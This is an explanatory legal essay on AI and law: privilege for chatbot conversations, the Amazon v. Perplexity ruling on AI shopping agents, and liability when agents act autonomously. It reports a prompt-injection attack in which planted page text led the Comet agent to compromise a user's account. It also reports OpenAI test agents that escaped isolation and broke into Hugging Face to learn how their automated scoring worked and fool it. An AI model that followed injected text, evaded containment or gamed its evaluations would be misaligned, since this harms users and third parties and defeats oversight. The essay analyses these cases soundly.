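The judges seem to disagree about whether a litigant's own preparations are protected if a lawyer hasn't asked for them, and that disagreement doesn't depend on the use of AI. Rakoff openly rejected *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier decision from his own district that protected such material. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) notes that he departed from other recent civil cases, in which courts followed a federal rule that expressly covers material prepared by a "party or its representative". The federal criminal rules also mention documents made by the defendant, but Rakoff read that provision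 as limiting only what a defendant has to hand over before trial, and the FBI had seized Heppner's documents with a warrant.

The judges also described AI differently, which gets most of the attention, but neither result would change if they had written only about the company behind each chatbot. Heppner would still have given his lawyers' information to Anthropic, an outsider, and OpenAI would still not have been Warner's adversary. According to JD Supra's *Do You Waive Privilege by Using AI?*, Rakoff said in court that the AI should be treated like a "person", but his written opinion relied on confidentiality and agency.

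### Is the machine an interlocutor?

In April 2026 Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now heads the American Arbitration Association, and Shlomo Klapper, the founder of a company that makes an AI platform for courts, criticised *Heppner* in the *Sedona Conference Journal*. According to eDiscovery Today's summary, *The Machine Isn’t the Interlocutor* (2026), they think Rakoff mistook a program that predicts likely text for an independent third party, and so asked whether the chats were privileged in their own right. They would ask whether the information was already privileged and, if so, whether putting it into a tool waived the privilege.

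McCormack and Klapper argue that using a technology should waive privilege only if it creates a risk the waiver rule was designed to address. These risks are that the recipient might testify, be forced to hand over the information, or choose to reveal it. In their view, Claude poses none of these risks. They point out that the American Bar Association lets lawyers use cloud services if they take reasonable precautions, although the providers reserve similar rights over the data. Under Rakoff's reasoning, they say, any document in Google Drive would lose its privilege.

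Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, accept that the terms of service are similar but defend the ruling. They find no specific authority for the list of three risks, but think Claude may create one of them anyway. Anthropic can train on users' inputs unless they opt out, and researchers have repeatedly made language models reproduce parts of their training data. In a January 2026 study, researchers extracted substantial portions of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other companies' models. An unusual combination of names and events that one user typed might therefore appear in an answer to another user. Langan and colleagues think this risk is above zero, though they concede it may be tiny.

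They also argue that a chatbot performs some of the functions of an interlocutor, because it composes new replies and may remember earlier conversations. This is less convincing, because the dictionary they cite defines an interlocutor as "a person", and how well a chatbot converses has little to do with whether the text stays secret. A chatbot that runs entirely on the user's laptop can converse just as well without sending the text to another company, while a company that stored the text would have it even if it never replied.

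McCormack and Klapper's test has a related problem, because it favours Heppner only if the recipient is the machine. Nobody can subpoena Claude, but a prosecutor can serve a warrant or subpoena on Anthropic, its employees can testify, and it can choose to disclose what it holds. The same is true of Google and a document in Google Drive, so a court can't apply the test to companies without endangering ordinary office work. It would be better to ask what the provider may do with the text besides store it and produce a reply. Training on the text is a real difference from cloud storage, though some cloud companies also use customers' data to improve their products.

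Kemp's criticism in *The First Federal AI Privilege Ruling Gets the Right Result* is narrower. He agrees that Heppner should have lost but objects that Rakoff relied on the broadest rights in Anthropic's policy without examining which version of the product Heppner used or whether he had allowed training. A user who had refused training would have a much better claim to confidentiality.

Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, would decide such cases without settling whether a chatbot is a tool or a person. Privilege already covers some confidential exchanges with people who aren't lawyers. In *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 case about an accountant, the court required the outsider's help to be "necessary, or at least highly useful" for consulting the lawyer. It saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer finds and one the client brings along.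 Roth and Wexler conclude that Heppner shouldn't have lost just because his lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, raise the similar case of a defendant who uses an AI translator.

The necessity test fits the translator better than it fits most uses of a chatbot. Some courts have held that an outsider's help must be nearly indispensable, and a chatbot is often just convenient. Roth and Wexler accept that the test wouldn't protect every request for a second opinion. But a client might need a chatbot to organise the facts for a meeting, especially if an overworked public defender has no time to do it. The client would still have to show that the exchange was confidential, so the provider's terms would matter too.

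### The rulings since February

On March 30, 2026, a federal court in Colorado followed *Warner* in *Morgan v. V2X*. Langan and colleagues report that the plaintiff was also suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer and used AI to review evidence. The court accepted that using AI technically discloses information to a third party, but thought the information was highly unlikely to reach an adversary unless someone used legal process to get it. The plaintiff therefore kept his work-product protection, but the court made him identify the AI tools he had used so that the defendant could check whether its own confidential information was safe.

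*Morgan* is the clearest of these rulings because the court could acknowledge that someone else was involved. An AI provider can be a third party without giving the other side access to what the user shares with it.

Legal process may be a more serious risk in criminal cases. In *United States v. Kim*, which Roth and Wexler cite, the government used a warrant to seek a defendant's ChatGPT prompts from OpenAI. Because OpenAI had the text, it didn't matter whether ChatGPT could testify. In June 2026 the defendant asked a New York federal court to block the warrant, saying that the prompts were connected to communications with counsel, and the government opposed the request.

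### Who has the words, and who knew?

It is best to start with where the data is held. As with the hotel's voice AI, if a model runs on the user's own computer and sends nothing out, there is no vendor to accuse of eavesdropping and no provider that receives confidential information. An organisation that runs its own system gets much of the same benefit. Morgan Lewis points out that Rakoff did not consider a private AI tool created by lawyers or a legal department.

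If a provider does receive the data, its terms of service can be used against the provider or the user. A provider's right to train on conversations helped Brewer argue that Otter was listening for itself, and it helped prosecutors argue that Heppner had given up confidentiality. Terms of service are much better evidence against a user like Heppner, who had accepted Anthropic's policy, than against other people on a call, like Brewer, who had not accepted any terms from Otter.

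Notice matters most to people other than the user. In a privilege dispute, the user knew about the AI, and whether the opponent knew is not at issue. In an eavesdropping dispute, a vendor that relies on its customers to warn everyone will not have consent from anyone they forget to warn. ZwillGen recommends that vendors obtain consent themselves or design the product so that nobody can use it without consent.

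Suppose a human receptionist in California had answered the guest's AI assistant in the hotel booking example. The guest agreed to the assistant's presence, but the receptionist did not. If the assistant's vendor keeps the call to train its model, the vendor and the receptionist are in much the same positions as Otter and Brewer. If the vendor deletes the call and has no right to use it, it can argue more convincingly that the assistant is only a tool the guest uses, like a telephone. The assistant could avoid most of the dispute by explaining at the start what the vendor will do with the call and asking whether the receptionist agrees.

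## Who is acting when an AI agent uses a website for someone?

An AI assistant can also book or buy through a website, but the website's owner may forbid AI agents. If a user sends one anyway, either the user or the company that supplies the agent may have accessed the owner's computers without permission, which can be a crime in the United States. In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider how anti-hacking law applies to such agents. It concluded in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI* that the user was probably the one who had accessed Amazon's computers.

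### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's own computer. It works like other browsers, but has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which a user can ask to buy toilet paper on Amazon, for example. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the process as the judges understood it:

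1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with what the user asked for.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser, which sends any resulting request to Amazon.

On this account, Amazon receives requests from the user's own computer, never from Perplexity's servers. If she has logged in, the requests come from her account.

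Perplexity argued that none of its computers had entered Amazon's, and that any intention to open a password-protected page, such as the checkout, was the user's. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers direct the shopping. According to Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical essay, Amazon's lawyer told the appeals judges that "everything stops" if you "sever the connection" between Perplexity and the user's computer.

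Amazon also accused Comet of hiding the Assistant's activity. A browser normally sends websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. Comet allegedly sent the same string as Google Chrome, so Amazon couldn't tell the Assistant from a person using Chrome. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of the site.

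Perplexity knew of Amazon's objections. Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025 and sent a cease-and-desist letter on October 31, according to HaystackID, an electronic evidence company, which cites the complaint. Amazon sued on November 4, and Perplexity responded with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation".

### Whose permission counts?

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal statute against hacking. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and a company that has suffered enough loss can sue. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026) lists what Amazon had to prove:

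- **Access.** Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
- **No authorisation.** It did so without permission, or went beyond the permission it had.
- **Information.** It obtained information from a protected computer, a term that covers any computer used in interstate commerce.
- **Loss.** The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

Either the user or Amazon might give permission here. The user was allowed into her own account and had invited the Assistant, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out.

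The Ninth Circuit had faced a similar conflict in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures offered a single page where people could manage several social networks, and its users gave it their Facebook passwords. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power Ventures carried on. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the ruling means that a platform can withdraw a company's permission even if users have willingly shared their passwords, and that the company breaks the CFAA if it continues after such a letter.

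The judges in *Power Ventures* compared Facebook to a bank, which can turn away a man carrying a shotgun even if a friend has lent him the key to her safe deposit box. The comparison fits a company that sends its own computers to the site, but it fits less well when the user's own computer connects to the site and an agent tells it what to do. That is more like the customer going to the bank herself while a friend tells her over the telephone which box to open.

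On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco applied *Power Ventures* and found that Amazon was likely to win. She granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a lawsuit continues. The injunction barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and, HaystackID reports, required Perplexity to destroy its copies of Amazon data its agents had obtained. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that two appeals judges suspended the order about a week later.

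Chesney said little in the short ruling about who had accessed Amazon, but that question became the main subject of the appeal. Stockopedia reported that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user could be seen as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on choosing the right analogy.

### "A tool, not a person"

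On August 4, Tung and two other judges unanimously cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, a commentary by Mike Masnick, reprints its main passages.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. Smith read "whoever" to mean a person, including a company. The Assistant couldn't be the one accessing Amazon because, however advanced, it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

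Smith then asked whether Perplexity had used this tool to access Amazon. He took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or a part of one. Under that definition, the user had accessed Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, but that alone did not mean it had entered the servers.

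The judges thought *Power Ventures* did not require a different answer, because that decision was mostly about authorisation. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the earlier court had assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures itself accessed Facebook. The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a trial court found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it passively collected data already sent to the user. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but in both cases the company's own servers did not connect to the website.

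Smith supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule also applies in a civil lawsuit, since "access" has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity were the intruder, its users might be guilty of conspiring with or helping it. Smith doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

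Amazon's claim under California's equivalent statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), failed for the same reason. The judges also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. HaystackID reports that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the claimed security risks. The judges thought an injunction would also limit consumers' choice and hold back a new technology.

Smith limited the holding to access under the CFAA on the evidence before the court, writing that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". He left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and whether it might control the Assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers. The court also did not decide whether Amazon could withdraw permission from a user's AI agent, since that question arises only if the agent's vendor accesses the site. In a footnote, the court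 preserved Amazon's right to regulate its users through its terms of service.

### Whose tool was it?

Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle who is acting through it. In 1988 Robert Morris released a worm, a self-copying program, that disabled parts of the early internet. Like the Assistant, the worm was not a person, as Techdirt points out, but Morris was still guilty under the CFAA. A company can also act through software, which is why Google failed in *Ambriz* when it argued that the law at issue there covered only persons. The difficult step in the Perplexity ruling is therefore deciding that the Assistant was the user's tool and not Perplexity's.

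The shopping requires both the user and Perplexity, so Amazon's point that it stops when the connection to Perplexity is severed doesn't settle who is acting. Educated Guesswork adds that Perplexity could supply a smaller model that runs on the user's computer without any connection to Perplexity. Amazon would be unlikely to find that product more acceptable.

But the path of the requests doesn't determine who is acting either. Some companies that collect data from websites route their traffic through ordinary people's home computers to avoid being blocked. The website receives a request from a private home, but most engineers would say that the data company is the visitor. If the location of the last computer in the chain always determined who was visiting, these companies could avoid the CFAA by using other people's machines.

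Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, compares two older cases in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). In the first, Cablevision offered a remote video recorder that stored television programmes on the company's equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. In the second, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets quickly, and Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman finds the facts murky, but understands that the brokers ran the software while RMG routed their requests through internet addresses associated with RMG to avoid blocking.

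Comet falls between the two. Its user starts the task, as Cablevision's customers did, but may choose only a goal and leave Perplexity's model to choose the product and every click. Unlike RMG, Perplexity doesn't pass requests through its own network, although it too makes its software harder to block. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a software provider does for its users, and warns that a provider that does too much may become the legal actor, though nobody has yet defined how much is too much. That would make lawsuits expensive and their results hard to predict.

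Before the ruling, CFAA specialist Orin Kerr proposed in Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA* that courts instead ask whether someone who uses another person's password is acting on that person's behalf. Kerr once gave his assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect students' work, and he writes that for legal purposes "she was me". He would treat someone who buys a customer's password to enrich himself the same as someone who steals it.

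Kerr's approach justifies the court's result better than the path of the requests does. The Comet user chooses Amazon, logs in, asks for the toilet paper and receives it. These facts would also make the purchase hers under contract law, and they stay the same wherever Perplexity puts its servers. If Perplexity instead used customers' accounts to compile a database of Amazon's prices for its own purposes, a court could treat Perplexity as the intruder even if every request came from a customer's laptop.

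However, *Power Ventures* is a precedent against this argument, because Power Ventures was also doing what its users wanted. Kerr reads that case together with *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data was probably not access "without authorization". The website owner's wishes seem to matter only behind a gate such as a password. Kerr wonders whether a shopping account is such a gate, since many shops use accounts mainly to track customers. Amazon's accounts hold order histories, addresses and payment details, so Amazon has a fairly good argument that they are private.

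The ruling on California's statute is less persuasive. CDAFA covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" it to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers choose the click that makes the browser send its next request, which sounds like causing input. The judges acknowledged that this definition may be broader than the federal one, but said the statute still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. They didn't explain why only one person can cause access. Lenity and the statute's purpose may justify the result, but the statute's wording favours Amazon more than the judges suggested.

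### Would a different design change the answer?

The ruling gives vendors a reason to have their agents reach websites through the user's computer. Wilson Sonsini advises vendors to avoid connecting their own systems directly to the sites their agents use. Only one of the designs below has been before the Ninth Circuit in an AI case, so the answers for the others are predictions.

| Design | Who probably accesses the website? |
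|---|---|
| Browser on the user's computer, model on the vendor's servers (Comet) | The user |
| Browser and model both on the user's computer | The user |
| Browser and model both on the vendor's servers | The vendor, or both |
| Browser on the user's computer, carrying out tasks the vendor chose for itself | The vendor |

An agent that runs wholly on the vendor's servers is the most important of these cases, because many AI agents work this way. Operator, which bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, used a browser on OpenAI's computers. In this setup, the vendor's machines contact the shop directly, as Power Ventures' machines contacted Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) also identifies more risk for agents that don't go through the user's computer.

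The user would notice little difference between the two designs. She types the same request, the same kind of model chooses the clicks and the same parcel arrives. It would be odd if the browser's location determined whether the vendor was a hacker. A court could call the remote browser the user's tool, much as Cablevision's customers made copies on Cablevision's equipment. But it would have to explain why the vendor, which operates the computer that enters the site, isn't accessing it as well.

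Suppose the user tells the Assistant to buy a printer if the price falls below $100, and it does so four days later while she is asleep. The delay alone shouldn't matter. UETA's drafters attributed an automatic order to a buyer who had set the conditions in advance, and this user chose the shop, the product and the price limit. If the order still goes through her browser, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning seems to apply.

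But a vendor may prefer to run delayed tasks on its own servers, because the user's laptop may be closed when the price falls. The vendor then loses the benefit of Comet's design. A delay also gives the shop time to change its rules. If Amazon banned the Assistant on the second day and the user didn't know, it would be hard to show that she intentionally entered without permission. A looser instruction, such as "Find me a cheap printer this month", also weakens the claim that she chose to visit Amazon, because it doesn't name a site.

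The judges acknowledged that more autonomous systems might require a different analysis. Autonomy makes it harder to say that the user is acting, but it doesn't automatically make the vendor the actor, particularly if the agent does something neither of them asked for.

### The case since August

On August 18, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. Amazon argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

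The lawsuit continues because the appeal concerned only the preliminary injunction. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported on September 21 that Amazon had filed an amended complaint. Amazon now alleges that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The allegation could matter a great deal because the ruling depended on how the judges believed Comet worked. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, the trial court could reach a different result without disagreeing with the Ninth Circuit about the law.

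Amazon has also blocked Meta's AI product Muse from its store. Amazon can block an agent without a court deciding who is acting, but only if it can recognise the agent.

### Should an AI agent have to identify itself?

Amazon's best argument is that a shop should know whether a customer or a machine is using the customer's account. In its complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon objects that Comet "covertly poses as a human customer". A shop that recognises an AI agent could ask the customer to confirm large orders, or look for signs that somebody else has taken control of the agent. Identifying Comet would be technically very easy for Perplexity, since the user-agent string is only a line of text.

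The security concern is real because language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions hidden in a page they are reading, a weakness that attackers exploit through prompt injection. Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated such an attack on Comet. When a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, text planted in the page led it to compromise the user's Perplexity account and pass on email. A similar attack could make the Assistant order goods for a thief, and Amazon would have to deal with the fraud even though it didn't choose the software.

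But Amazon wanted the string partly so that it could block the Assistant, so identifying the Assistant honestly would have meant losing access to the store. Amazon also has commercial reasons to exclude it, since sellers pay to have their products shown prominently in search results and an AI agent can ignore those advertisements. Amazon's complaint that Comet degrades its "individualized shopping experience" is hard to separate from this interest, and a customer who uses Comet has presumably decided that she can do without that experience.

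Educated Guesswork notes that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave, like Comet, often use Chrome's user-agent string, because some websites work badly with browsers they don't recognise. Perplexity is in a weaker position than those companies because Amazon had specifically asked it to identify its agent. Still, a false label has little to do with who entered the computer, and it would fit better in a fraud claim. Amazon's complaint included a claim under the CFAA's separate fraud provision, but Amazon did not press it on appeal.

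Several organisations supported Perplexity because they feared how Amazon's theory would affect other software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) jointly with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others. EFF argues that users operate the tool, so Perplexity doesn't access the site. If browser makers were responsible for every visit their users made, a website could sue them over features it disliked. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a site that forbids ad blockers and then sues a browser maker for including one.

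The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which works on free speech, raised concerns about research in their joint *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The Knight Institute explains that journalists and researchers study online platforms with scrapers and browser extensions, often through accounts that volunteers let them use. If a platform could make such projects count as hacking by sending a letter, it could stop investigations of its own conduct.

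These are strong arguments against using a criminal statute, but they don't show that AI agents should be allowed to conceal themselves. A legislature could require shopping agents to identify themselves and forbid large shops from excluding an agent merely because it competes with their own services or ignores advertisements. Amazon could then protect its customers' accounts without deciding which software they may use. Researchers would need an exception from the identification requirement, because a platform that recognises an investigator can show them something different from what other users see.

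### What can happen to the user?

The ruling protects vendors by treating the user as the one who accesses the site, so the website's remaining claims may be against the user. Techdirt draws this conclusion and notes that the record industry spent years suing its own customers. A frightening letter may make a user give in even if the company would never go to court.

A criminal charge seems unlikely for ordinary shopping. The user has permission to enter her account, and under *Van Buren* she doesn't break the CFAA by looking at information she is entitled to see, even if the website's owner dislikes her purpose. Her position would be worse if Amazon closed her account and told her to stay away, and she then had an AI agent log in through someone else's account.

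The terms of service are a more realistic problem. Schwarz points out in *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* that they apply to Amazon's customers and not to Perplexity. A customer who sends Comet to her order history may break the rules that AI agents must stay in the public parts of the site and identify themselves. She can't easily comply with the identification rule, because Perplexity decides how Comet identifies itself. She is still responsible for that choice, even though she may not know about it.

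Amazon would struggle to prove that one customer's toilet paper order caused it much loss, and suing customers would be bad publicity. But it can suspend an account without suing. Schwarz reports that customers have already had accounts suspended, though the suspensions were later reversed. For someone with years of purchases and subscriptions in one account, losing it could be worse than paying modest damages.

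Perplexity could still face other claims. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property) and tortious interference, which can include persuading customers to break their contracts. After *hiQ*, LinkedIn obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction on other grounds, including a finding that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, according to Ropes & Gray. Amazon can't make the same contract claim unless Perplexity has agreed to its terms. A tortious interference claim wouldn't require such an agreement, and it would put the dispute between the two companies that can change how Comet works.

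If a user gets into a dispute with a shop, she may also lack the evidence to defend herself. HaystackID observes that the record of what she typed, which pages the agent read and which buttons it pressed may be partly on her computer and partly on the agent vendor's servers. She may be able to download her chat history, but she probably can't get the vendor's technical logs without its cooperation or a subpoena, and the vendor may routinely delete them before she asks. If the agent bought something she never requested, those logs could be the only proof of the mistake.

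## Who is accountable when an AI agent does what nobody asked?

When an AI agent buys something nobody requested, it is hard to describe the agent as its user's instrument, because nobody was trying to buy anything through it. Contract law can still handle the purchase, since it protects a shop that relies on a normal-looking order. A rule is harder to find when an agent harms a stranger who wasn't dealing with anyone, or when the law punishes only people who meant to do wrong. Both problems arose in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

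### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had given the agents exercises in exploiting software weaknesses. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, later spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

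Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by accident and were looking for another way to get a passing score. Judging by their written reasoning, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had apparently never put in place. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

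The investigation can't settle whether OpenAI was careless, because the agreement with the company left the effectiveness of its safeguards out of scope (Greenblatt, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which means endangering or obstructing the public at large. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports Bonta's allegations that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while testing them, had evidence that its protections could not contain them, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI officials allegedly told his office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major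 AI lab". No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but the court might instead count, for example, each person OpenAI misled. The other demands could cost much more. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants a judge to change how the company works and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

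### Did anyone intend it?

The break-in is fairly easy to attribute to OpenAI, which built the agents, started them, ran them and wanted the test results. OpenAI could object that it wasn't using them "for that purpose", in the words of UNCITRAL's Model Law, but nobody else was either.

Criminal guilt is a separate question, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers only persons and requires intention. OpenAI is a legal person, but there is no public evidence that anyone there planned or wanted the attack. The conviction of Robert Morris for his worm doesn't help a prosecutor much, because Morris meant the worm to enter other people's computers and only the damage went further than he intended, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to stay inside the test.

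Fraud has the same gap, as in the Law Commission's example of the AI system that sends investors false messages. The gap exists in civil claims too, because the English wrong of deceit also requires someone who knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If a dealer's AI agent invents a clean accident record for a used car, the buyer may have to rely on a claim that doesn't require dishonesty, such as the one Moffatt won against Air Canada.

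A court can look for the missing knowledge in a person, as the majority in *Quoine* did with the programmer. At OpenAI, it might find engineers who knew that agents sometimes escaped. Someone who knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason may be reckless, and recklessness is enough for some offences but not for those that require intention.

The Hugging Face case is strange because the plan exists in writing. If employees had exchanged these messages, a prosecutor would need little else. Could a court treat the agents' reasoning as OpenAI's own state of mind? In *Meridian*, Lord Hoffmann attributed two managers' knowledge to their employer because the purpose of the rule required it. But the managers were people who could have told their employer what they were doing, and the employer could have disciplined them.

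Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, partly support this approach. They cite experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and formed their own strategies, and propose factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. That could work in a claim for compensation, where the company would pay damages, but in a criminal court it would mean convicting the company of a plan that none of its people had.

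Bonta's claims mostly avoid this problem because they concern what OpenAI knew and told the public, so he doesn't have to prove that anyone there meant to hack anything. There is some precedent for this. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, even though they hadn't meant to poison anyone.

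### Risky agents without intentions

Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin, had proposed a general answer before any of this happened, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They worry that rules that base liability on intention could shield anyone who uses AI. To prevent this, they propose two methods that the law already applies to people and companies.

One method is to ascribe an intention. A man who fires a gun into a crowded room can't escape liability by saying that he didn't want to hit anyone, because the law treats him as having intended what he knew was practically certain. Ayres and Balkin would likewise presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other method is to ignore intention and compare conduct with an objective standard, usually what a reasonable person would have done. Where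 the law requires a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

They mean that the people behind the program are responsible, not the program itself. People can be responsible as users on whose behalf it acts, as those who should have trained and supervised it properly, or as hosts who offer a risky program to others. The aim is to prevent anyone from lowering their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

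Ayres and Balkin argue that there is no reason to apply a subjective test to a program, because it has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. The US Supreme Court applied such a test to a person in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 case about online threats. It required proof that the speaker understood how threatening the words were, because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of misjudging what is legal.

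However, the defendant is a human being or a company, and a developer who could go to prison for an unforeseen act of their software may well abandon useful work. This matters little if the only consequence is compensation, since the law routinely makes people pay for carelessness, but it is a serious objection in criminal cases, where the proposal would treat careless testing as hacking.

The two methods can also lead to different results. How well OpenAI had secured the test matters a great deal if a court asks about reasonable care, but is irrelevant if the court presumes that the agents intended to break into Hugging Face and attributes that intention to OpenAI. Ayres and Balkin lean towards reasonable care in their examples. When a language model falsely claims that someone committed crimes, they would compare the model to a badly designed product and ask whether its designers had chosen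 the training data carefully, filtered the output and tested the model.

The description "without intentions" fits a chatbot that makes up a fact better than it fits hundreds of agents that divided up work over several days. But the proposal works without that description, because even an agent with real intentions has no money, and the victim would still need to sue the people who released it.

It is less clear what reasonable care requires when nobody knows how to make these systems reliable. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, proposes designing AI agents to obey the law and warns of agents doing things that would be illegal if a human did them. A court could ask what a company did to prevent that kind of conduct in particular. OpenAI's remark about every major lab suggests judging a company by the industry's usual practice instead, but courts don't have to accept that standard.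 In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although hardly any tug company supplied them.

### Negligence

In most countries, a victim who has no contract with anyone involved would start with a negligence claim. The California Legislature's bill analysis *AB 316* (2025) summarises the state's existing general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property.

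The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks negligence can also do most of the work in England and Wales. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, who advised on the July 2026 statement by Lavy and colleagues, summarises its conclusions:

- A careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.
- So is the developer of an application with a narrow purpose.
- The maker of a general-purpose model is usually not liable for uses it could not foresee.
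- If an AI system causes harm while acting autonomously, its developer or deployer is likely to be liable unless the harm was unforeseeable.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that, under the statement, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. This is sensible. If a clerk approves every payment, a bad payment may be the clerk's fault, but if the developer has built the system to work without a clerk, fewer other people could be at fault.

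Almost everything then depends on what "foreseeable" means. In negligence law, the kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but the details don't. Otherwise a deployer could call nearly any accident unforeseeable, because an AI agent's exact behaviour is rarely predictable. If OpenAI had reason to think its agents might leave the test and attack somebody, it didn't also need to foresee that they would choose Hugging Face. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so it matters when OpenAI's staff found out. Each incident that becomes public also makes it harder to call the next one unforeseeable.

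Hugging Face might have trouble recovering damages in negligence. Courts in both England and California are reluctant to award them for purely financial loss, and most of what a company spends after a break-in is loss of that kind, such as the cost of investigators, lawyers and staff time. The statement is also not binding, although Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive.

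### Why can't a company be liable for its AI as it is for its staff?

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for the wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This seems an obvious model for AI agents, and Ayres and Balkin draw on it.

The taskforce rejects the idea that an employer can be vicariously liable for an AI agent under English law. As Mishcon de Reya explains, vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a wrong that another legal person has committed and is also liable for. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't be liable, so the employer has no liability to share. The employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who uses AI carelessly.

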